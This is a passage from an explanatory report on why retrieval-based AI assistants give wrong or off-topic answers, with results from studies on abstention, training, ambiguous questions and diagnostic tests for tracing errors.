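The experiment shows that an effective safeguard can lower a model's score on ordinary accuracy. It doesn't test whether developers have rejected such safeguards for this reason. The models also had no documents, so applying the result to RAG is an extrapolation. The check may work less well in RAG, because a model that misreads a policy can give the same wrong answer twice, as agents in the Treasury test sometimes did.

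In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) applied this kind of scoring to three commercial products that answer from documents. They uploaded one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and later discovered that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer. They kept those 18 to test whether the products would decline to answer, and asked every question three times.

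| Product | Accuracy on all questions | Answered when the document lacked the answer | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's, with Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.588 |
| OpenAI's, with GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.757 |
| CustomGPT.ai's, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.645 |

Google's product ranks first on accuracy but last when errors carry a penalty of 9. When the products answered, all three were right 97% to 98% of the time, so they differed mainly in when they declined. The penalty scores count any answer to the 18 questions as an error, even a true one, because no document supports it. Of Google's 53 answers to these questions, 33 were true, presumably from memory, and an ordinary accuracy test would have counted those 33 as correct.

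The products seem to follow different rules when a search finds little. CustomGPT.ai's product usually abstained when its search returned no sources. Google's search returned passages for practically every question, and the product almost always answered. For this reason, Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for CustomGPT.ai, attribute much of the difference to how each company set up its product, which would make it partly a design choice and not just a property of the model. The 18 questions are too few to separate the two more cautious products, but the gap between those two and Google's is too large to be chance.

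### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

If the scoring argument is right, a model will stop abstaining when training never rewards it for doing so. Reinforcement learning allows a direct test because it has a model try answers and then makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers use this kind of training heavily to improve reasoning, often with mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

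Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small open models with the scoring of an ordinary test, giving 1 point for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one or "I don't know". Before and after training, they gave the models problems that were unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the problems in one such set beforehand and 8% afterward. Refusals also fell in the other three models.

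In one math problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a board and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The task is to find the erased number. In the original version, the list starts with 1. Without that detail, many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way made up a condition, that the list had 18 numbers, and answered 37. An assistant might similarly assume that Norway has the same hotel limit as Germany.

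The team then replaced 10% of the training problems with unsolvable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of the unsolvable problems in the same set, compared with 8% after ordinary training. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although all its training problems were mathematical. Its accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 90% to 85%. One of the four models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, hardly changed until 30% of its training problems were unsolvable.

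The same models abstained more or less often depending on what earned a point, which is causal evidence that the reward affects abstention. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the tests used retrieved documents. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily reduce abstention, but it can when every training problem has an answer.

Methods for restoring abstention usually make a model decline more answerable questions too, and some barely work. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on examples in which 20% of the answers were "I don't know". It then abstained on at most about 2% of Musique questions, compared with 11.8% before this training, apparently because the other 80% of the examples had taught it to answer. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, which its developers had trained to abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable *Minecraft* questions,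 compared with 35.7% for the model it was based on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. An assistant that simply declines more often could produce a similar effect, even if it is no better at recognizing when the documents lack the answer.

### A refusal that a familiar name can switch off

Scoring and training explain why a model might learn to guess, but not what happens inside it when it guesses. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers traced part of this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that each correspond to a recognizable idea.

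The researchers found that the model declined to answer by default. A question activated features linked to being unable to answer. If the question named someone familiar to the model, features for a known answer also became active and suppressed the refusal. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined when asked the same about Michael Batkin, a made-up name. When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features, the model replied that Batkin plays chess.

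This suggests that some hallucinations arise when the model recognizes a name but doesn't know the fact in question. Recognizing the name can switch off the refusal, and the model then has to produce an answer. The intervention is good causal evidence for this model and these prompts, but it tested recall from memory, with no company documents in the prompts.

A context full of familiar company terms might have the same effect. The question about Norway mentions employees, hotels and limits, and the 2026 policy discusses all of them. If those matches activate the features for a known answer, they could suppress the refusal even though the Norwegian limit is missing. The Anthropic study did not test this hypothesis.

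Some results fit the hypothesis that familiar material makes a model less likely to refuse. In *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a model declined 99% of questions on subjects outside its document collection, but only 66% of unanswerable questions on subjects the documents covered. In the *Minecraft* test, each question followed a short scene from the game, such as a player riding a horse across the plains, and all ten models tested abstained more often when the scene was removed. But distracting passages could equally explain both results, since a question on a covered subject retrieves more of them and removing the scene also changed what the search retrieved. The rise in abstention after a first search also counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which any familiar material has this effect.

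A company could separate the two explanations by adding a notice that names Norway but contains nothing like a hotel limit, such as the canteen hours at its Norwegian office, and then asking many times for the hotel limit in Norway. It could repeat the test with the same notice about an office in another country. If the assistant invents a limit for Norway more often with the Norwegian notice, the country's name is probably part of the cause.

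## Why does it answer a different question from the one asked?

The travel-portal reply is true and supported, but unlike an invented hotel limit for Norway, it doesn't answer the question. A relevance hallucination like this can arise when the model ignores part of the request, makes an assumption about something the employee left open, answers a more familiar question, or follows the topic of the passages it received. Experiments support each of these explanations, although the evidence for the last is thin.

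### When part of the request goes missing

*Beyond Facts* (Hao, Yu and You, 2025) calls a reply that departs from the request an intent hallucination. It breaks each request into intent constraints, short statements that each express one requirement. The question about the German hotel limit has four: the reply must give a hotel limit, and the limit must apply to Germany, to 2026 and to employees.

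An intent hallucination occurs when a model answers according to a different set of constraints from the one in the request. It can ignore a constraint, which is called an omission, or respond to something that the request doesn't contain, which is called a misinterpretation. For example, if the assistant ignores the word "employees" and replies that the 2026 limit for contractors in Germany is 140 euros, that is an omission, even though the reply is true and supported by the documents.

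Hao and colleagues built FAITHQA, a dataset of 20,068 requests. About 5,000 test for omission by asking for a list, story or poem that meets several conditions. The rest test for misinterpretation by leaving out a text that the task needs. For example, a model has to judge how well a response answers a query according to an article, but the response, the query or the article is missing. The model should point this out.

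To score a reply, a language model extracts the constraints, sorts them into mandatory, important and optional ones with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and judges whether the reply meets each one:

constraint score = 10 × (weight of the constraints met) / (weight of all constraints)

All four constraints in the hotel question are mandatory under these rules. The reply about contractors meets three of them, so it scores 10 × 9/12 = 7.5, which Hao and colleagues would class as partial satisfaction. An employee would find it useless. The share of replies with a perfect score is therefore more informative than the average score:

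| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| List things that meet several conditions | 49% | 37% | 57% |
| Write a story | 38% | 34% | 29% |
| Write a poem | 40% | 60% | 51% |
| Judge a response, with one text missing | 9% | 29% | 7% |
| Relate three articles, with one missing | 12% | 15% | 7% |
| Summarize and compare three articles, with one missing | 6% | 9% | 4% |

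In one example, GPT-4o was asked for three European explorers who had sailed around the world before the 18th century and were not born in England or Portugal. It listed Ferdinand Magellan, even though it noted in the same entry that he was originally from Portugal. Hao and colleagues observed this mostly with well-known names, which suggests that a strong association can outweigh a condition in the request.

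They also conclude that models do worse as the number of constraints grows. In the list task, longer requests got a lower share of perfect replies in 16 of 21 comparisons, but a higher share in the other five. The longer requests also tended to be about less well-known subjects, so the number of constraints may not explain the whole decline.

The models date from 2024 and none were reasoning models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The tasks with a missing text also mix two kinds of error, because a model that makes up the missing article and analyzes it has committed a factual hallucination as well.

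### When the question leaves something open

Sometimes the model answers a different question because the employee left out a detail that determines the answer. *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions* (Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with questions about Indian mutual funds. Investors can buy each fund through a Direct plan or a Regular plan, which hold the same investments but charge different fees. Over the same three years, one fund returned 14.72% a year in its Direct plan and 13.97% in its Regular plan. If someone asks for the fund's return without naming a plan, both figures are correct, but only one applies to that investor.

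The team's first study used 22 questions, each with one precise wording and two vague ones. Three models received the questions with no data, with a "thin" record, or with labeled records. A thin record held one figure, and it was unclear from the figure's name exactly what it measured. The labeled records held every candidate figure, each with a clear description.

For 14 questions, the thin record held a different figure from the one requested, and the models answered wrongly 96 times out of 126. With labeled records, they answered wrongly 7 times out of 126. Across all the usable thin records, only one of 162 answers included a question to the user.

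In one case, GPT-4.1 was asked how much money investors had added to equity funds in a month, after withdrawals. The record listed 84,955 as "growth", meaning the change in the funds' total assets, which also depends on market prices. GPT-4.1 gave this number as the net inflow, overstating the true figure by a factor of 2.9.

That answer is false, so it is a factual hallucination and, more precisely, a conflation. By the study's main coding, 44 of the 96 wrong answers were conflations. The other 52 were what Yadav and colleagues call silent readings, answers that are true under one interpretation but don't specify which. These are relevance hallucinations in the strict sense. AI models coded the answers, and their codings differed on how to divide the errors between the two types but largely matched on which answers were wrong.

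Newer models varied widely on the same test. GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong 38 times out of 126 and usually pointed out the ambiguity or asked about it. Gemini 3.8 Flash was wrong 99 times. The researchers made the records ambiguous on purpose, so these results don't show how often the problem occurs in practice.

Clear labels may not account for all of the improvement from 96 errors to 7, since the labeled records also contained the requested figure. To separate the two effects, Yadav and colleagues gave three small models the same single figures under accurate names. When the record concerned a different company, fund, plan or method of calculation, the number of falsely labeled figures fell from 42 to 10 out of 54. When it held a measure closely related to the requested one, such as the change in assets instead of the net inflow, the number barely changed, from 59 to 57 out of 72. In those cases,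 the models seem to have taken the label from the question even though the record contradicted it.

Rewriting the questions to name the required field barely reduced the number of wrong answers, from 131 out of 558 to 130. The study did not test why, but one likely reason is that 96 of the 131 original errors involved thin records. Rewording a question doesn't explain what "growth" measures or add a figure that the record lacks. A third of the questions were also already precise.

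A second study gave eleven current models labeled figures for both plans. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol always mentioned the open choice in the answers that both automatic coders classified the same way. Of the 149 answers that did not mention it, 140 came from five other models. Some questions did not say whether the investor had paid in once or every month. The 81 answers to these questions that did not mention the choice all assumed a single payment, even though the investor had written of investing "since 2021".

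A model may have the deciding fact and still not use it. In a third study, Gemini 3.1 Pro looked up an investor's status as a non-resident in all 15 runs of one test, but in 14 of them it repeated a figure calculated for residents. The researchers had chosen this model because it failed in earlier trials. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash looked up the deciding facts unprompted and gave the right answer in all 20 of their runs.

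### Why OpenAI's theory leaves these errors out

OpenAI's preprint gives the example of a user who asks about phones and means landlines, but gets an answer about cellphones. The preprint's theory does not cover this error, because it classifies each pair of prompt and response as either valid or erroneous. In the mutual fund case, "The fund returned 14.72% a year" is a good answer for an investor in the Direct plan but a misleading one for an investor in the Regular plan. The prompt and response are identical, so neither label fits both investors. OpenAI suggests extending the theory with "hidden context", meaning information that is absent from the prompt but needed to judge the answer.

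The travel-portal reply is different because anyone who reads the question can see that the reply doesn't answer it. The preprint's main theorem could cover such replies, since it allows any set of responses to count as errors. The preprint excludes them from its account of hallucination only because it defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods.

The preprint's argument that benchmark scoring rewards guessing applies to ambiguous questions, because most benchmarks give no more credit for asking for clarification than for answering "I don't know".

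### When the assistant should ask

Yadav and colleagues recommend that an assistant first use what it knows about the user to interpret an ambiguous question. If the meaning is still unclear, it should say which interpretation it has used and name the alternatives that would change the answer. It should ask the user to clarify only when it has no basis for answering, and decline when the data cannot answer the question.

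Suppose an employee asks, "What is the hotel limit?" If the assistant can see an approved trip to Germany, it can give the German limit and say it assumed the question was about that trip. If the company operates in only three countries, the assistant can list all three limits, which is quicker than asking. If the policy covers 80 countries and nothing indicates the destination, the assistant should ask. It doesn't need to ask whether the trip is to Berlin or Munich if the limit is the same in both.

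The choice between asking and assuming depends on costs. If a wrong answer costs 1, a question back to the user costs k, and the most likely interpretation is right with probability p, then asking is cheaper when:

k < 1 − p

If the model has a 90% chance of having understood the question correctly (p = 0.9), asking the user to clarify is worthwhile only when the inconvenience is less than a tenth of the harm a wrong answer would do. At p = 0.5, the inconvenience can be up to half of that harm.

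Models can easily end up asking users questions too often. Yadav and colleagues told one open model, gpt-oss-20b, to state what the question asked for and what each field measured before it answered. With thin records, its wrong answers fell from 38 to 9 out of 53, but it asked the user something in 33 cases, up from 1, and its plainly correct answers fell from 11 to zero. It also asked in 21 of 53 cases with labeled records, where it had no need to. They calculate that this check is better than both leaving the model alone and having it always ask, but only if a needless question is between about half as bad as a wrong answer and about equally bad.

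### When a familiar question takes over

An employee might ask how to withdraw an expense claim and receive instructions for submitting one. Submitting is the more common request, and the two questions share most of their words. No published test seems to cover this exact situation, but researchers have studied a similar one by making small changes to famous puzzles.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles slightly to make each answer obvious. One puzzle describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. Can all the chameleons end up the same color?

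The answer to the original puzzle is no. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the third by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For only one color to remain, the other two counts must both be zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of three. Here, the differences are 2, 2 and 4. The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can pair off and all become maroon, so the answer is yes.

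If a model worked only from the text in front of it, the edited puzzles should be easier. They turned out to be harder:

| Model | Original puzzles (97) | Edited puzzles (97) | Edited puzzles (subset of 64) | Same 64, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 75% | 80% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 87.6% | 59.8% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 55% | 66% |
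| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 33% | 52% |

The last column shows a control, in which the team kept the logic of 64 edited puzzles but changed the setting, for example by turning the chameleons into fans of rival football clubs. All nine models did better on these versions, so part of the difficulty came from the resemblance to the famous puzzle. A single model's gain could be chance, since o3's five points amount to only about three puzzles. But if rewording made no difference, the chance of all nine models improving would be only about 1 in 500.

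People also found assumptions or steps from the original puzzles in 38 of o1's 97 written solutions to the edited versions. Of those 38, 22 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and reached a wrong answer. Reasoning models did better than most of the other models, and o3 did no worse on the edited versions of the 64 puzzles than on the originals.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues found a larger effect in reasoning models of the same generation (*PHANTOM RECALL*, 2025). They wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. Leading models solved nearly all the originals, but o3 solved only 59.7% of the variants, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 54.4%.

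In the newest test of this kind, the models ran with reasoning turned off. For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) removed the trick from 30 riddles. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the name of the horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so no trick is needed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. People scored 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered ones.

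To check for memorization, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better the models could recite a riddle, the more often they solved it and the less often they solved its altered version. This is good evidence that the models answered the familiar riddle instead of the one in the prompt. The models were tested with reasoning turned off, so the results don't show how much of the problem remains in 2026 models that reason before they answer.

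Details in the question can also make it look like a familiar type of problem. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants to get their car washed at a car wash 50 meters from home and asks whether to walk or drive. Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking because the distance is short. That advice suits a short errand, but this person needs to drive to get the car there.

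Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on 1,145 tasks. Each task included numbers that suggested a calculation and a practical obstacle that made the calculation pointless. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized the obstacle and declined to proceed in 54.8% of cases, compared with 45.5% for GPT-5.5 and less than 30% for eight of the 12 models. Models did worse on tasks with more numbers. These results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept questions that another model had already failed.

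In many of the failures, the model had the relevant information but did not use it. In 21.7% of its answers, GPT-5.5 mentioned the obstacle and carried out the task anyway. When Wu and colleagues removed the original framing and asked directly about the obstacle, models could often supply the fact they had failed to apply. Hu and colleagues similarly found that models can have all the facts they need and still choose the more familiar option.

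### When the retrieved passage sets the topic

If the policy devotes one line to the German hotel limit and two pages to the travel portal, a model might summarize the portal material instead of answering the question. This is a plausible explanation for the travel-portal reply, but there is little direct evidence for it.

The closest evidence comes from FAITHQA tasks in which a text was missing. Models had to judge how well a response answered a query according to an article. When one of these texts was missing, they often judged how well the response summarized the article instead. In one case, the query was missing, and GPT-4o praised the response for capturing the article's main points. The available text had evidently changed the task the model performed. But an employee's question is normally in the context, unlike the query in this case.

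Other experiments show that material near the question can influence which question the model answers. When Zhang, Huang and colleagues placed a math problem in the middle of many others, most of the wrong answers matched a neighboring problem. In Yadav and colleagues' study, swapping the columns in a table changed which investment plan the answer mentioned first in 61 of 84 pairs of answers. Those answers gave both figures with the right labels, so the layout changed only their emphasis.

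The results with thin records also fit this explanation. The lookup tool returned one figure, and the models usually built their answer around it. The ambiguity of the record and the models' tendency to use whatever they retrieved could both have contributed, and the study does not separate them. A cleaner experiment would keep the question and the sentence containing the answer the same, and vary only how much of the surrounding passage is about another topic.

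### How automatic scores measure relevance

RAGAS, a software package for evaluating RAG systems, measures relevance by working backward from the answer. *QuIM-RAG* (2025) and *REANIMATOR* (2025) both use this method. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that it could be answering. A program then compares the embeddings of these questions with that of the user's original question:

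answer relevance = (1/n) Σ_i cos(E(q), E(q_i))

Here q is the original question, q_i is one of the n reconstructed questions, and E is the embedding. Cosine similarity, cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

The following similarities are invented. The original question is "What is the 2026 hotel limit for employees in Germany?"

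| Reply | A reconstructed question | Three similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The 2026 limit for employees in Germany is 180 euros." | What is the 2026 hotel limit for employees in Germany? | 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "The 2026 limit for employees in Germany is 160 euros." | What is the 2026 hotel limit for employees in Germany? | 1.00, 0.95, 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "The 2026 limit for contractors in Germany is 140 euros." | What is the 2026 hotel limit for contractors in Germany? | 0.94, 0.90, 0.86 | 0.90 |
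| "Book your room through the travel portal." | How do I book a hotel room? | 0.55, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.49 |

The method easily detects the travel-portal reply. It gives full marks to the wrong figure of 160 euros, which is acceptable because RAGAS measures faithfulness separately. The high score for the reply about contractors is a more serious weakness. That reply answers a different question, but the two questions share a general subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings are likely to be similar. A constraint score would at least reflect the missed condition.

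An answer that leaves its interpretation of the question unstated may score even higher. A model would probably reconstruct the investor's question almost exactly from "The fund returned 14.72% a year", and the score would not reflect that the figure belongs to the wrong plan. The bare reply "180 euros", by contrast, is correct but might score poorly because a model could hardly reconstruct the question from it.

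*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reports that answer relevance was not reliable enough to evaluate a complete RAG system. Subject specialists who reviewed the outputs found two other RAGAS measures suitable, faithfulness and factual correctness. The study covered only telecommunications, but the doubts it raises about cosine similarity probably apply elsewhere too.

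Using a language model as the judge does not solve the problem of silent readings. Yadav and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol to judge the answers based on thin records. When also given a description of what each field measured, it identified 40 of the 44 falsely labeled figures but accepted 42 of the 52 silent readings. Each of those answered the vague question as worded. To catch them, a judge would need either instructions to check whether the answer states its interpretation or a correct answer for every interpretation. The study tested neither.

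Human annotation can make irrelevant answers look rare. In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) had experts mark every error in 4,000 answers to Arabic questions about Islam, history, science and geography. Of the 2,419 marked passages, 1.5% were labelled nonsensical or irrelevant.

The figure is low only in small part because it counts spans, which gives more weight to answers with several separate errors. An answer with a wrong date and an invented source adds two spans, while one that misses the question entirely adds only one. The 1.5% is about 36 spans, and if each covered a whole answer, those answers were still only about 2% of the 1,789 with errors.

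The choice of questions probably matters more. Bekhouche and colleagues revised or removed any question that was ambiguous or had several defensible answers, so the model had few chances to choose one interpretation without saying so. Their rules for marking errors also target false or unsupported claims, so an accurate answer to only half of a question could go unmarked. All the answers came from one model with 9 billion parameters, and the study describes no retrieval, so no retrieved passages could have led the model off topic. A company whose employees ask vague questions about long policies could see a much higher share of irrelevant answers.

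## How can the cause of a particular wrong answer be found?

A wrong answer alone rarely identifies its cause. If the assistant says 160 euros, it may have received only the 2025 policy, mixed up the two policies, or recalled a common figure that happens to equal the old limit. These causes should produce different results when someone changes the context and asks again. For example, changing the 160 in the 2025 policy to 165 should change the answer to 165 if the figure came from that policy, but leave it at 160 if the figure came from memory.

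### Six tests in order

The order of the tests below is based on reasoning, and the test that takes the least effort comes first. The individual tests resemble experiments from earlier sections, but no published study seems to have evaluated the whole sequence.

1. Read the context that the model received. If the passage with the answer is missing, there was a retrieval error.
2. Supply the right passage alone. If the answer is now correct, the other passages contributed to the error. If it is still wrong, the model may be relying on memory, misreading the passage or misreading the question.
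3. Restore the full context, but replace the rival records with neutral text of about the same length. If the error disappears, conflation is the likely cause. If it remains, but the right passage alone gave a correct answer, suspect distraction or length.
4. Remove the documents altogether. If the model gives the same wrong figure, its memory can supply that figure.
5. Restore the documents and change one fact, everywhere it appears. If the answer changes to match, it depends on that fact.
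6. Rephrase the question without changing its meaning. If most new wordings give the right answer, the original wording was part of the problem.

Seekr's study of Treasury statements used conditions much like the second and third tests, but without neutral text to keep the length constant.

The table shows what each test should produce for three of the wrong replies in the hotel example, if each has a single cause.

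| Test | "160 euros", by conflation | "150 euros", from memory | Travel-portal advice, from misreading the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the 2026 employee policy in the context? | yes | yes | yes |
| Supply that policy alone | 180 | 150 | portal advice |
| Replace the 2025 and contractor policies | 180 | 150 | portal advice |
| Remove all documents | no answer, or another figure | 150 | no answer, or general booking advice |
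| Change the 2026 limit from 180 to 187 | 160 | 150 | portal advice |
| Change the 2025 limit from 160 to 165 | 165 | 150 | portal advice |
| Ask "How many euros a night may an employee spend on a hotel in Germany in 2026?" | 160 | 150 | 180 |

Changing the 2025 limit is the most informative test for the 160-euro reply, because it doesn't change the length or order of the context. The new figure should be plausible, since models sometimes ignore a document whose figure looks absurd. For the portal advice, the company could also remove the policy's pages on booking. If the model then answers the same question with the limit, those pages were probably why it went off topic.

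Each test needs several answers, because a single correct one could be chance. Suppose the assistant gives a wrong limit 28% of the time. After a change that makes no difference, it would still answer correctly 72% of the time. It would give ten correct answers in a row only about 4% of the time (0.72 to the tenth power), so ten repetitions are a reasonable minimum here, and a rarer error would need more.

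### Changing the evidence or the wording

Researchers have used the fifth and sixth tests on a large scale. For *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,344 pairs of contexts for the same questions. One context in each pair contained the key fact, and the other had that fact removed, blurred or replaced. They instructed the models to answer only from the context.

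Of 39 models, 35 answered when the fact was missing more often than they abstained when it was present. Testing only one context from each pair, either with or without the fact, would have hidden many of the failures. With reasoning turned off, Qwen3.6-27B answered 78.5% of questions correctly when the fact was present and abstained on 72.2% when it was missing, but it did both for only 55.2% of questions. Every model also sometimes gave the correct answer when the fact was missing, presumably from memory, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the document.

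Kim and colleagues tested rewording by asking two models each question in up to 30 equivalent ways, and also varied the instructions and the temperature. With ten rewordings, at least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the questions the models had first got wrong. For another 36%, the models gave a confident wrong answer every time. Adding more rewordings made little difference to these classifications.

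Kim and colleagues supplied no documents, so their percentages don't apply to a company assistant. They also count a single success as proof that the model can reach the answer. That standard would be too weak for the hotel case, because a model picking at random among 180, 160 and 140 will soon pick the right one. A company should look for a wording that consistently produces the right answer.

### Splitting the question into parts

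An answer can be wrong about only one part of a question. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) therefore divide each question into facets, smaller questions that each need one fact. For each facet, the system retrieves the five passages, or chunks, most similar to it.

The results go into a Facet×Chunk matrix, with a row for each facet and a column for each chunk. Each cell records how similar the chunk is to the facet and how well it supports the model's answer. A separate language model estimates that support:

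support = P(the chunk implies the answer) − P(the chunk contradicts it)

The score runs from −1 to 1, and the highest score in a row counts as the support for that facet. In an invented example, the model answers "The limit is 160 euros", and the row for that facet, turned on its side, looks like this:

| Chunk | Similarity to the facet | Support for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 employee policy | 0.84 | −0.95 |
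| 2025 employee policy, without its title page | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 2026 contractor policy | 0.80 | −0.60 |
| Canteen notice | 0.21 | 0.00 |

The wrong answer scores 0.96 because the 2025 chunk no longer includes its date and implies a limit of 160 euros. A citation to that chunk would be valid only in the sense that the chunk contains the claim.

Elchafei and colleagues then have the model answer each facet in three modes. In strict mode, it must use only the retrieved chunks or reply that there is no answer. In soft mode, it may combine them with memory, and in the third mode it gets no documents. The pattern of successes and failures places each facet in one of five categories. The team tested three models on medical questions and on general questions based on Wikipedia:

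| Category | Pattern | Medical | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | the search finds nothing relevant and strict mode gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Overridden | strict mode fails, but soft mode or memory alone succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | the chunks are on topic but contradict or do not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | memory alone fails, but strict mode succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
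| Robust | all three modes succeed | 19.0% | 13.6% |

The data don't establish Elchafei and colleagues' conclusion that models ignore good evidence four to seven times as often as the search fails to find any. Strict mode also fails when the chunks are on topic but lack the answer, and in that case declining is correct. In one example, the question was which Oklahoma player took part in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game. Strict mode gave no answer, while the other modes named Billy Vessels. The best chunk had a similarity of 0.82, but the support score for the soft-mode answer was 0.00. The case fell into the "overridden" category, although the chunks may not have contained the answer.

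The results for individual models raise the same doubt. All three received the same medical facets and used the same search method, so search failures should be about equally common, but they ranged from 0.1% for Llama-3-8B to 20.6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The categories evidently depend on how readily a model declines to answer as well as on what the search found. They are still useful for diagnosis, provided someone reads the chunks before deciding that the model ignored them.

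### Tracing an answer by removing text

The manual tests become slow when the context has a hundred sentences. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, automated the removal. Their program repeatedly deletes a random selection of sentences and measures how probable the original answer remains. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

Here p is the probability of the original answer, v_i is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 otherwise, and b is a constant. The weight w_i estimates how much sentence i contributed. The fitting method sets most weights to zero, since a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

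Suppose deleting the sentence with the 2025 limit lowers the probability of "160" from 0.48 to 0.05. The left side of the formula falls from about −0.1 to −2.9, so that sentence gets a weight of about 2.9. The sentence with the 2026 limit would get a negative weight, because deleting it makes 160 more likely. If the model answers 150 from memory, no sentence should have a large positive weight.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sentences that cause a model to make a statement from sentences that support the statement. Ordinary citations are meant to show support. If a model misreads a policy, a search for causes should find the sentence it misread, even though a search for support may find nothing.

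Removal is much less reliable for deciding whether an answer came from a document or from memory. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested this with six models. Removing one passage at a time gave AUCs of 0.54 to 0.67, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and removing the whole context gave 0.62 to 0.75. ContextCite, tested on one of the models, scored 0.507. This is probably because the same fact can be in both the document and the model's memory. If a model remembers a limit of 180 euros and the policy also gives 180, deleting the policy changes little, whichever source the model used. Changing the policy to 187 helps distinguish the two sources, so the sequence includes that test as well as removal.

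Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, used removal to detect unsupported sentences. A language model scores each sentence of a finished answer twice:

gap = average log-probability of the tokens with the documents − average without them

A small gap suggests that the sentence doesn't depend on the documents. Bouke compared this score with trained verifiers, which are models built to check whether a text supports a claim, and with a 14-billion-parameter language model acting as judge. The table gives the AUC for ranking unsupported sentences above supported ones, using the best version of each verifier:

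| Method | RAGTruth (mixed tasks) | TofuEval (meeting summaries) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone, no training | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap and other simple features, trained | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| AlignScore, trained verifier | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck, trained verifier | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language model as judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

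The gap's main advantage is that it takes much less computation than the judge. With a 1.5-billion-parameter scoring model, it reached 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh as much. It did worst on short factual answers, which the scoring model could often produce from memory. The labels are also imperfect, because people disagree about which additions are supported.

Bouke's program also returns the passage whose removal affects a sentence most. Three annotators checked 120 supported sentences and found that this passage fully or partly supported 82.5% of them. But the method only shows which passage makes a sentence likely for the scoring model, which had not written the answers. The model that wrote them may have used a different passage.

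### Reading the model's internal state

*Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell whether an answer came from the context or from memory. When a known fact came with an unrelated passage, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory. When both sources contained the answer, it attributed 87.1% to the context. The second result addresses the case in which removing the context fails, although nobody can check directly which source the model used when both agree.

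In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) looked for errors that repeating a question does not expose. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answered questions about company filings using supplied excerpts. Wang asked each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight repeats agreed with it. On the main dataset, FinQA, 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong.

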